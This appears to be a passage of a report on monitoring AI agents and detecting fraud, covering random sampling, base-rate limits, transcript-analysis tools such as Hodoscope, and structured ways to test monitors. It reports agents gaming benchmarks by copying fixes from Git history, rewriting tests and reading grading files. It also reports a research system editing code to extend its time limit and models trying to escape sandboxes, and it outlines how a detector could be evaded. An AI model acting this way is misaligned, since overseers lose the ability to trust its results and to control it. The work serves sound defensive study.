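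Real accounts rarely match this neatly, because some goods will be in transit and the company may have paid for others in advance. Someone has to explain these differences, and a patient thief could keep a fraud small enough to hide among them. Reconciliation also usually happens after the payment, and as Lu notes, shutting down an agent can't necessarily undo what it has already done outside the company. Delaying large payments until the warehouse confirms delivery would prevent some losses, but suppliers would have to wait longer for their money.

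Checking a result can be much easier than doing the task. Lu gives the example of stopping an agent that has started other programs. A separate verifier doesn't need to understand the agent's work to check whether those programs are still running. The verifier's instructions and evidence must be out of the agent's reach, and a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered.

The same applies to limits and logs. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI whose experiments exceeded their time limit. The system should have made the experiments run faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An agent that can edit its own log could remove evidence, even if it only meant to tidy up a file. The company should use the agent's log to learn what the agent tried to do, but rely on the bank's records for what was paid.

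Saltzer and Schroeder compare a reliable record of a break-in to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can get into but only by leaving visible damage. They warn that computers rarely offer this assurance, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the internal records. Sending a copy of each record to a separate machine, where the agent can't change it, makes a break-in harder to hide.

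### When the outside source is corrupt

Outside confirmation doesn't help if the attacker controls the source, as Musica's group controlled McKesson's Canadian suppliers. Suppose an approved cleaning firm bills the company for 50 visits that never happened, again at $900 each. Warehouse staff have no deliveries to count, so the company relies on a site manager to confirm each visit. If the manager is taking a share of the money, every invoice will have a genuine signature.

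Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege requires two keys for an important action, held by different people or organisations, so that deceiving or bribing one of them isn't enough. The company could apply this by requiring both the manager's signature and a matching entry in the building's door records, which a different department keeps.

The two sources must be independent in practice. Lu recommends having different supervisors assess risky actions, but warns that they may all rely on the same incorrect information. If three language models read the same forged signature, their agreement adds little evidence. A door record adds more, unless the manager can also edit it or lend the cleaners a pass.

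### Inspecting a random share in depth

Even if the company has no door records, or the manager has corrupted them too, it can thoroughly investigate a small random sample of all invoices, for example by asking people who work in the building whether the cleaners came. The fraudsters can't avoid selection by making an invoice look ordinary, because the company chooses at random.

Suppose the company selects each invoice independently with probability r. A harmful invoice escapes inspection with probability 1 − r, so an attack that needs n harmful invoices escapes completely with probability:

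(1 − r)^n

If the company inspects 2% of invoices, the chance that all 50 false cleaning invoices escape inspection is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The table shows how the chance of escape depends on the size of the attack and the share inspected.

| Harmful inputs in the attack | Chance that all escape if r = 2% | Chance that all escape if r = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 50 | 36% | 5% |
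| 150 | 5% | Less than 0.1% |

For 400 invoices a month, the higher rate means about 24 investigations instead of 8. A single harmful payment will still almost always escape inspection, so the company should also inspect every large payment. If a thief splits a large payment into smaller ones to avoid this rule, random inspection is more likely to catch at least one of them.

The same arithmetic applies to agents' transcripts. If a company read a random 2% of them, it would miss an incident confined to four runs, like the one involving Claude Opus 4.7, about 92% of the time. The sample also has to be drawn from a complete set. Anthropic's first search left out a set of runs, so it could not have found any incident in them. The company in the example should therefore choose payments from the bank's records, because the agent's records may be missing some.

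Together, these measures handle the example very differently from the original denylist.

| Input | With the denylist | With all three designs |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice from a fictitious supplier | The agent pays it | The system refuses because the supplier isn't approved |
| Real invoice with forged bank details | The agent pays the thief | The payment goes to the real supplier's account on file |
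| 50 invoices for boxes that never arrived | The agent pays them | The agent may pay them, but reconciliation shows $45,000 missing |
| 50 cleaning invoices with corrupt confirmations | The agent pays them | The agent pays them, but a 2% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one |
| Form on a website that nobody considered | The agent submits it | The system refuses because the website isn't approved |
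| Urgent invoice from an honest new supplier | The agent pays it immediately | The supplier waits for approval |

The 64% figure holds only if inspectors recognise every false invoice they examine. If they have an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance that the whole attack escapes detection rises from 36% to about 61%. The formula becomes (1 − rq)^n, where q is the chance of recognising a harmful input on inspection.

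But mistakes are often not independent. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors don't know about this kind of fraud and will miss every example, the attack escapes about 68% of the time, and inspecting more invoices can't bring this below 50%. Nasrudin's guards, who searched him at every crossing, had the same problem. The company might do better to have people who know the building check some invoices and people who know the cleaning trade check others, rather than have the same inspectors check twice as many.

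## Finding harmful behaviour that nobody has listed

Companies that run AI agents can look for kinds of misbehaviour they haven't listed in advance by searching the agents' behaviour for patterns worth human review, such as unusual actions. This is called unsupervised monitoring. It is difficult because harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, and many harmless actions are unusual too.

### Ten true alarms among ten thousand false ones

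Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about ten harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in a thousand will be correct. If each alarm takes a minute to check, 21 people will need eight hours to check one day's alarms.

The share of alarms that are correct is:

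bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Raising d to 100% would give the company one more correct alarm every ten days. Cutting f to 0.001% would leave about ten false alarms a day, and about half of all alarms would be correct.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this arithmetic to computer security. He imagined a small site whose computers logged a million records a day, about twenty of which came from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. He thought, based on research on people who run power stations and factories, that most operators would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

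Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, worry less about false alarms. They argue that when an event is rare, people can easily check the flagged cases by hand, so evaluators should concentrate on catching every instance. This works for their example, an agent that deletes a database, because few harmless actions look like that. It doesn't work for a search for anything odd, because many harmless actions are odd and would be flagged too.

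If the company's one reviewer has time to read 100 of the 10,000 alarms and picks them at random, the chance of seeing at least one harmful action is about 9%. Because the outcome depends on which 100 the reviewer reads, the practical task is to rank actions rather than sort them into harmful and harmless.

A detector's overall score can show little about how accurate its top-ranked picks are. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) predicts failures by scoring how unusual each run of a coding agent was. The AUROC was 0.747 on one collection of runs and 0.653 on another, but the ten most unusual runs were all failures in the first collection, compared with only two of the ten in the second.

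### A judge that had to be told what to look for

Software developers usually record every change to a project with a program called Git. In SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix known bugs in real projects, this record sometimes included later changes. Some agents ran "git log", which lists changes, found the fix that human programmers had made, and copied it.

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these commands and asked whether the behaviour was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the exploit, the model flagged the same command.

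This is a single example, and the first answer was reasonable, since programmers run the command for innocent reasons every day. The second prompt nearly stated the answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the informed judge would also have flagged innocent uses. Still, it shows that a capable model may not work out for itself why an ordinary command matters in a particular test.

A broader instruction can help. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) asked language models to look for any unintended information that let an agent pass without doing the task. The models found agents copying fixes from the Git history in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. But the same check flagged almost every run of CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark in which agents are supposed to look for hidden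 information.

Mohl and colleagues estimate that, across all the benchmarks in their test, the check caught 70% of real cases and wrongly flagged 16% of other runs when GPT-5.4 was the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 42% and 5%. At these rates, people can review the false alarms from about a thousand benchmark runs, but not from a million actions a day.

### Mapping what one group does more than the others

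The user of Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, supplies transcripts in two or more groups, such as runs by different models on the same tasks. Hodoscope uses language models only to organise the actions, so that the user can see which are distinctive and judge them.

The tool splits each transcript into single actions, and a language model summarises in two short lines what the agent did and why it probably did it. The summaries leave out the names of files and projects. If an agent displays lines 360 to 380 of a particular file, for example, the summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". Without this step, actions would tend to group by project instead of by behaviour.

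A second model converts each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. A method known as t-SNE then places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones close together. For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, by placing a small smooth bump on every action and averaging the bumps. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_(g′≠g) f_g′(p)

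Here f_g(p) is the estimated density of group g at point p, and K is the number of groups. The made-up example below uses three agents and replaces density with the share of each agent's actions in four areas of the map.

| Area of the map | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | A minus the average of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source files | 38% | 43% | 39% | −3 points |
| Running tests | 30% | 31% | 35% | −3 points |
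| Editing code | 20% | 25% | 23% | −4 points |
| Reading the project's history | 12% | 1% | 3% | +10 points |

Reading the project's history is agent A's least common activity, but the only one that stands out. The map would show that area in red, and a reviewer could click individual points to read the original actions.

Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the most distinctive action, then repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of w × r, where w is a weight for distinctiveness and r is the distance to the nearest action already chosen. The weight is 1 for the most distinctive actions and 0.1 where the group matches the others. For example, a highly distinctive action only 0.2 units from one already chosen scores 0.2, so an ordinary action 3 units away, which scores 0.3, comes first. This stops the reviewer from reading the same discovery repeatedly and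 gives ordinary-looking areas some attention.

Most of the cost comes from the summaries. One run on 11,855 actions cost about $35, so a million actions a day would cost about $3,000 at the same rate. Cheaper models worked about as well in the tests below.

The general approach predates AI agents. In *Understanding Intrusion Detection through Visualization* (2006), Axelsson and Sands combined the base-rate argument with pictures of web-server and network activity for people to inspect.

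### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software library and asks an agent to write it again. OpenHands, which develops coding agents, uses it in a public ranking of models. Zhong and colleagues compared the transcripts of 15 models and noticed an unusual cluster of Git commands in those from MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark had left the library's full Git history in place, and the model was finding the original code there and copying it.

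*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the repair, which was to give agents a copy of the project without its earlier history. OpenHands then reran the benchmark.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 seconds | 1,404 seconds |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 seconds | 2,947 seconds |
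| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 seconds | 1,033 seconds |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 seconds | 2,921 seconds |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing, because its score fell by more than half and it took nearly four times as long. The results for the other four models are less certain. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, those four models' scores each fell by only two tasks, which could partly be chance. DeepSeek's model also got faster.

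The flaw in Commit0 was new, but somebody had reported the same exploit on SWE-bench in September 2025, so the researchers had a good idea of what a cluster of Git commands might mean. The discovery is therefore better evidence that the method can find a known kind of misbehaviour where nobody was looking for it than that it can reveal a kind nobody has thought of.

Two further tests used known exploits. One compared iQuest-Coder-V1, a model that had used the Git trick on SWE-bench, with four other models. The other compared GPT-5's behaviour on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, with its behaviour on the ordinary versions of the same tasks. The map separated several ways of cheating, including rewriting tests and adding code that treated the tests as a special case. Each investigation took the researchers under ten minutes and required reading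 at most 12 actions.

### How soon a reviewer finds something

To measure the time saved, Zhong and colleagues recorded how far down Hodoscope's suggested order the first confirmed misbehaviour appeared. They repeated this ten times on random halves of the data. They then removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
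| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper, older models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method beats random reading by a factor of 6 to 23. It also beats the standard clustering method, even though the researchers used the correct answers to tune the clustering. Summaries helped most for iQuest, where they moved the first case from position 31 to position 3.

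Comparing groups is the central idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the figure of 62 varied greatly between repeats. In the other two tests, starting with whatever the model did most often in one part of the map worked about as well. These results support the whole procedure better than they support the comparison.

The misbehaviour was also far more common than in the opening example. It made up 17.3% of the target model's actions on Commit0, 3.3% for iQuest and 1.1% on ImpossibleBench. The random results follow almost directly from these shares. If 1.1% of actions are bad, someone reading at random will need to read about 90 to find one. In the opening example, only ten actions in a million are harmful, which is about a thousandth of the share on ImpossibleBench. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster,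 so their results don't show that Hodoscope would find those ten.

The positions also rest on the assumptions that the reviewer knows which group to examine and recognises misbehaviour on sight. The first matters little, since reading the top few actions for each of 15 models is still quick. The second is more doubtful, because a person who sees one "git log" command may dismiss it just as the language-model judge did. Unlike the judge, though, the person can see from the map that one model ran such commands much more often than the others, which is a reason to ask why.

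### When misbehaviour doesn't stand out

Hodoscope works best when misbehaviour is more common in one group than in the others, and some independent evidence suggests that this happens. Two people who read agents' runs for *AgentSpy* (2026) found six tasks in which an agent had read the test files used to grade it. All six involved the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

If every group misbehaves equally, however, the subtraction removes the evidence. In the earlier example, agent A's visits to the project's history would not stand out if B and C also spent 12% of their actions there. Models with similar training may well share bad habits. In Anthropic's sandbox simulations, both Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out in most runs. Comparing those two would probably have hidden the problem, but comparing either with Mythos 5.1, which never tried, should have made it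 obvious. A reviewer can try several comparisons but can't know in advance whether any group is well behaved.

Sometimes no clean comparison exists. A company with one agent that pays invoices could compare the agent's behaviour this month with last month, but new suppliers and seasonal orders would also change that behaviour, and a fraud that ran through both months would not show up as a difference.

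Another option is to compare successful runs with failed ones. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used a language model to describe 2,981 runs of computer-using agents in its own words, without knowing which had passed. Agents abandoned a program's graphical interface for the command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. This comparison needs only a record of which runs passed, but most of what it reveals will be inefficiency or confusion rather than harmful behaviour.

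Harmful actions can also look ordinary. Hodoscope's summaries leave out specific names to group similar actions together, so paying a false invoice and paying a real one might both become "Paid an invoice / For settling a supplier's bill". The recipient's name may be the only thing wrong with the false payment. A user could change the instructions to keep recipients' names, but only after realising that they matter.

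Axelsson warned in 2000 that attackers might gradually teach a self-learning detector to treat their behaviour as normal. Someone who understood Hodoscope could spread harmful actions across every group or choose actions whose summaries resemble common ones. The agents in the three tests were exploiting benchmarks and didn't know about the map, so they had no reason to avoid standing out on it. Catching them is weak evidence of how the method would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

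### Other ways to explore transcripts

Most other tools start with a user's question. Docent, released by the research organisation Transluce in 2025, turns that question into a precise description of a behaviour and searches transcripts for examples. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) team used it to search agents' logs for shortcuts and other problems. They also found that one agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test examples in its instructions. The team had already finished evaluating that agent and had to discard the results.

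*Transect* (2026) helps at a later stage, when a reviewer wants to understand a suspicious run. It places an agent's activities, errors and other events on a timeline, with links to the original transcript, but the user must first decide which kinds of activity to label.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to open-ended discovery. It divides the work between language models called scouts and investigators. Scouts read a sample of transcripts and propose patterns. Each investigator then tests one pattern against every transcript and reports how common it is. In one collection of wrong answers to expert-level questions, the system found that 94 of the 112 runs that used Python had code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

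Experts who used these reports to improve an agent raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts using the best alternative system. This is good evidence that the tool explains failures, but Manglik and colleagues did not set out to measure whether it finds misbehaviour. A scout could miss a rare pattern because it isn't in the scout's sample. If 1% of runs contain the pattern and a scout reads 30 runs at random, it has a 74% chance of seeing no examples. A scout could also read an example and treat it as routine, as the judge did with "git log".

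Hodoscope avoids that last problem because it doesn't use a language model to select what is interesting, but it needs a suitable comparison and a person's time. A company could reasonably use both methods, since they would probably miss different things.

### From a discovery to a standing check

Once someone has found a new kind of misbehaviour, people can use much simpler methods to look for it again. Zhong and colleagues counted misuse of the Git history in Commit0 with a simple rule that matched commands for listing or retrieving earlier versions. Such a rule works well in a benchmark where agents have no good reason to run those commands, but in ordinary programming it would often flag routine work.

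Removing the Git history is a better fix where it's possible, because it doesn't depend on recognising each command. But the libraries in Commit0 are public, so an agent with internet access might find the original code elsewhere, which a rule about Git would not catch. This would be another case of Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy.

When no simple rule can catch a newly discovered behaviour, researchers can show a language-model judge examples of it. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. Their original instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to tests. To these instructions, they added six examples that they had picked from the map in under ten minutes.

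| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Detection rate without examples | Detection rate with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The detection rates are for a false positive rate of 5%. GPT-4o-mini gained the most in AUROC, 6.5 points on a scale of 100, but still caught nothing at that false positive rate. The examples helped GPT-4.1 but made the best judge much worse. Zhong and colleagues suggest that strong models may focus on the listed patterns at the expense of their own broader reasoning, even though the instructions described the list as incomplete. They tried only one set of examples, so a different set might do less damage. Anyone adding a newly discovered behaviour to a judge's instructions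 should measure whether the judge still catches everything it caught before.

Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the transcripts that a monitor did not flag, since reading only the flagged ones can't reveal what the monitor misses. They also advise repeating the whole validation whenever a new model takes over the judging.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of turning a discovery into a reusable test. A user describes an undesirable behaviour in plain language, and a language model writes a program to search for it. The program scans stored sessions without calling a language model, and a cheap model then checks the candidates the program finds. In a collection of about 250,000 sessions from coding and general-purpose agents, the average search covered 128,297 sessions and left 706 candidates to check.

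With the same budget for language-model use, this method found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 for a model that read sessions directly. When people reviewed 100 of the resulting cases, both reviewers agreed that the behaviour was present in 84.

Each confirmed case becomes a test. Another model receives the transcript up to just before the bad decision, and a panel of language models grades what it does next. Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of these tests on average. But only about 28% of all responses repeated the original misbehaviour, and most of the failing responses fell short in some other way.

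Min and colleagues exclude behaviours that a program can't search for, because having a language model or a person read every session would cost too much. Finding those behaviours still requires exploration, which a benchmark's maintainers have to repeat because new models may find new shortcuts. After the Commit0 discovery, Neubig announced that OpenHands would make tools like Hodoscope part of its regular analysis.

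## Testing a monitor against unlisted attacks and estimating what remains unseen

Tools such as Hodoscope can reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only after an agent has done it. A company would rather find the gaps in its monitor beforehand, by testing it with inputs its designers didn't consider. The designers can't easily write these tests, because they have probably already built checks for every attack they could think of. To find others, they can start from the assumptions built into the monitor, or ask people who think differently to attack it.

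### Making imagination routine

The 9/11 Commission counted a lack of imagination among the US government's main failures before the attacks. It recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing" the exercise of imagination, and added that this would take more than finding an expert who could imagine aircraft as weapons.

The Commission pointed to a method analysts had developed after Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Analysts using it think of ways an enemy might attack, work out what signs would precede the most dangerous attacks, look for those signs and prepare defences. The Commission found little evidence that agencies had regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda, except to the group's interest in nuclear, biological and other such weapons.

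The FAA's analysts had imagined a suicide hijacking but set it aside as unlikely. A routine for imagining attacks therefore also needs some way to keep people from dismissing the ones they come up with. For a monitor, the simplest way is to run any test that takes little effort, because testers can send a harmless imitation of an attack without thinking the attack is likely.

### Listing what a plan depends on

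Assumption-based planning looks for weak points in a plan instead of trying to predict events. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when forecasts based on current trends were becoming less reliable. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change those plans significantly when it proved false.

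Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the five steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The planner first lists the assumptions, such as good weather, a free table and a working car. Next, the planner picks out those that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable to events. The other steps are to choose warning signs to watch (the weather forecast), take "shaping actions" that make an assumption more likely to hold (reserving the table), and take "hedging actions" in case it fails anyway (asking a neighbour today about borrowing their car).

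Unwritten assumptions cause the most trouble. The planner may never consider whether the guest likes seafood, although one question would settle it. Dewar notes that organisations also forget assumptions they once made deliberately, because these become standard procedure. He recommends showing the list to somebody new, with a note that it includes every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. This invites the newcomer to add any that seem too obvious to mention, and Dewar says that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

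The company with the invoice-paying agent could apply this to its monitor. Suppose a language model reads the agent's transcript after each task and can pause the agent until an employee responds. The table lists some of the assumptions behind this design. The company would run the tests on a copy of the system, using accounts it controls.

| Assumption | What would break it | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
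| The transcript shows everything the agent does | A program that the agent started keeps running after the task ends | Have the agent schedule a job that writes the word "test" to an empty file an hour later |
| Harm is visible within a single task | Small payments add up to a large one | Pay a dummy supplier $1 in each of 30 tasks, with the test limit set at $20 |
| The employee giving instructions is honest | An employee openly requests a false payment | Ask the agent to pay a dummy supplier for goods that nobody ordered |
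| The monitor can read whatever the agent reads | An invoice arrives as a photograph | Send a photographed invoice marked "test, do not pay" |
| Somebody responds to an alert within an hour | The alert comes during a holiday | Raise a practice alert on a Sunday night |

For the first assumption, the company could count the programs still running when a task ends. It could shut them all down automatically as a shaping action, and cap the day's payments as a hedging action. The cap would limit the loss even if the money left by a route that isn't in the table.

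The company could also break two assumptions at once, since Anthropic's audits of its models missed dangerous behaviour that appeared when two conditions coincided. Five assumptions make only ten pairs to test.

Dewar's second step is risky in security work because planners must judge which assumptions could plausibly fail. In 2000 the FAA would probably have said it was safe to assume that hijackers wanted to survive. Dewar and colleagues also caution that warning signs may be deliberately misleading. It seems better to test every load-bearing assumption that can be tested with little effort, and to use judgments of plausibility only to decide which of the more demanding tests to run.

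### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how parts of a system control one another. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-hire company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement caused the devices to disable them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device was a monitor whose designers had assumed that only a thief would move a car with the engine off.

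An analyst begins by listing the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers, each of which gives commands and receives feedback, and asks how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that. According to Leveson and Thomas, a command can be unsafe in only four ways: the controller fails to give it when it is needed; gives it when doing so causes harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, if the command is continuous, stops it too soon or continues it too long.

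Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, the monitor (controller) fails to give (type) the pause command (command) while the agent is paying a fictitious supplier (context), so the company loses money (hazard). The table applies all four types to the same command.

| Type of error | Example | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor doesn't pause the agent | The agent pays for goods that nobody ordered | Send a $1 invoice from a dummy supplier for imaginary goods |
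| Pausing the agent causes harm | The agent has cancelled one delivery but not yet booked its replacement | Pause it at that point in a practice booking |
| The pause comes at the wrong time | The bank has already sent the money | Count how many $1 test payments leave before the pause takes effect |
| The pause has the wrong length | It ends automatically before anybody has read the alert | Leave a practice alert unanswered overnight |

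The third row shows a flaw that is visible without running the test. This monitor reads a transcript only after the task is over, so it can't stop a payment made during the task. A list of frauds might not have exposed this flaw, because it affects every fraud on the list equally.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is reasonable, since a command is either given or not, and if given it has a time and perhaps a duration. But there is no complete list of possible contexts. Braking is safe when an aircraft is landing but dangerous when it is taking off, and an analyst who never thinks of take-off will miss the danger. The anti-theft device's designers could have filled in all four categories without thinking of ferries.

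Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One unsafe command they identified was a shutdown order given after the agent had already produced harmful output. They traced this to two possible causes, neither of which a more accurate monitor would fix: the staff recognise the danger but their approval procedure takes too long, or the warning is delayed before it reaches them.

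They also used a related method to study how ordinary work can gradually weaken safeguards. For example, a company may delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, or keep a monitor tuned to the old model after upgrading the agent. These examples are good reasons to repeat the tests after every upgrade, but the method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards.

### Thin evidence for structured analysis

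Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, make the strongest claims for it. They report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. For details they refer readers to workshop presentations. Some of the extra scenarios may be unimportant or impossible, so a longer list is not necessarily better. Their better evidence comes from analyses of systems that had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about. In some of these cases, only STPA found the cause.

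Results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people would identify different hazards from the same documents. They used language models to generate candidate scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which ones they considered. They worked from public documents and did not check whether the hazards occur in practice, so they describe their results as candidates for a company to investigate. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found language models effective at working through a similar checklist, but a model that quickly produces plausible entries can still miss an important one.

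In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) reports that a more formal version of the procedure was more repeatable and often caught previously unknown flaws, though it had more rules and took longer to teach. Thomas helped develop STPA, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

The evidence for assumption-based planning is weaker still. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method works, and proposed judging theirs by whether planners found it useful. Dewar's book adds some encouraging cases. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out that a manufacturer's plans relied on continued economic growth, and the market turned down before the company finished considering the alternative. But nobody counted how often the method missed an important assumption, or compared it with an unstructured discussion of the same length.

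These methods are still worth trying on a monitor because they take little effort and an engineer can check their output directly. If an analyst suggests that a photographed invoice might get past the monitor, the company can test one that afternoon.

### Paying strangers to find confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tested a way to get outsiders to think of cases that a classifier's designers might miss. They worked with classifiers that helped advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech or adult content. Some kinds of hate speech were so unusual that the designers had probably never thought of them. The paper mentions real examples of hatred towards dwarves and data miners.

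Random checks are a slow way to find such mistakes. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages will include about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier will miss about one of them. Reviewers would also have to look through about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

Another common approach is to check the cases where a classifier is least certain. This finds many mistakes, but not the ones it makes with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to submit pages the classifier would get wrong. Trusted reviewers then checked the submissions.

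The first designs didn't work well. Workers had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers let them see the classifier's result immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages it had wrongly flagged, which were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some also sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the job in two so they could ask specifically for missed pages. They also made the bonus proportional to the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents for a mistake made with complete confidence.

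For comparison, student interns checked a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's levels of confidence.

| Classifier | Mistakes among pages in the sample | Mistakes among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

A quarter of the mistakes that workers found were pages the classifier had passed with 100% confidence, whereas most of the mistakes in the random sample were borderline cases. The researchers also trained new classifiers on each set of mistakes and found that learning from one set helped little with the other. The mistakes that workers found were consistent enough for a classifier to learn from, which suggests that they came from whole areas the original classifier handled badly rather than being isolated errors.

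The percentages probably overstate how often the workers succeeded, because workers could see the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and drop pages it had judged correctly. The 27% doesn't count any pages they dropped. The more persuasive result is that paid amateurs found serious mistakes that the usual check had mostly missed.

Later projects used similar incentives. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest to find pictures that image classifiers mislabelled. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers saw a simple rule that approximated how a classifier reached its confident answers, and had to find an exception.

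All these projects told people what counted as a mistake. Workers could find an unlisted kind of hate speech because reviewers could recognize it as hate speech. A company that wants to discover unlisted kinds of harm has to decide what it will pay testers for without describing the attack. It could pay for outcomes, such as money reaching a dummy account or a marked file leaving the test system, however the tester achieved them.

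### Prompting auditors to think like the fraudster

Auditors face people who know roughly what they will check. *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) describes a laboratory game in which some participants played auditors with limited resources and others played managers who could misstate accounts. The auditors concentrated on accounts that were more likely to contain errors for ordinary reasons. The managers took advantage by misstating the apparently safe accounts more often.

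Bowlin then asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected and how they would respond. These auditors gave more attention to the apparently safe accounts. *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, an earlier version of the study, shows that they mostly did this by adding work rather than moving it from the risky accounts. The prompt improved coverage but made the audit more expensive.

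Hoffman and Zimbelman (2009), in *Do Strategic Reasoning and Brainstorming Help Auditors Change Their Standard Audit Procedures*, gave practising audit managers a case with a high risk of fraud. They asked some to consider how the client might be hiding a fraud, others to discuss the case in groups, and a third set to do both. A panel of fraud experts had identified which changes to the standard audit plan would be effective. Both the prompt and the discussion led to better plans, but doing both was not significantly better than doing either one. A small organisation could therefore get much of the benefit by having one person ask how somebody would hide from the monitor.

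Because the experiment relied on the experts' list, it also would have given an auditor no credit for an excellent check that none of the experts had considered. The study is therefore good evidence that auditors can learn to plan more like fraud experts, but weaker evidence that they can anticipate something new to everybody.

Without such help, a warning may lead people to do more of the checks they already do. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) describes an experiment in which auditors learned that a client had a serious weakness in its controls. They rated the risk of fraud higher and changed their plans, but mostly to check larger samples, which was no more effective at uncovering fraud.

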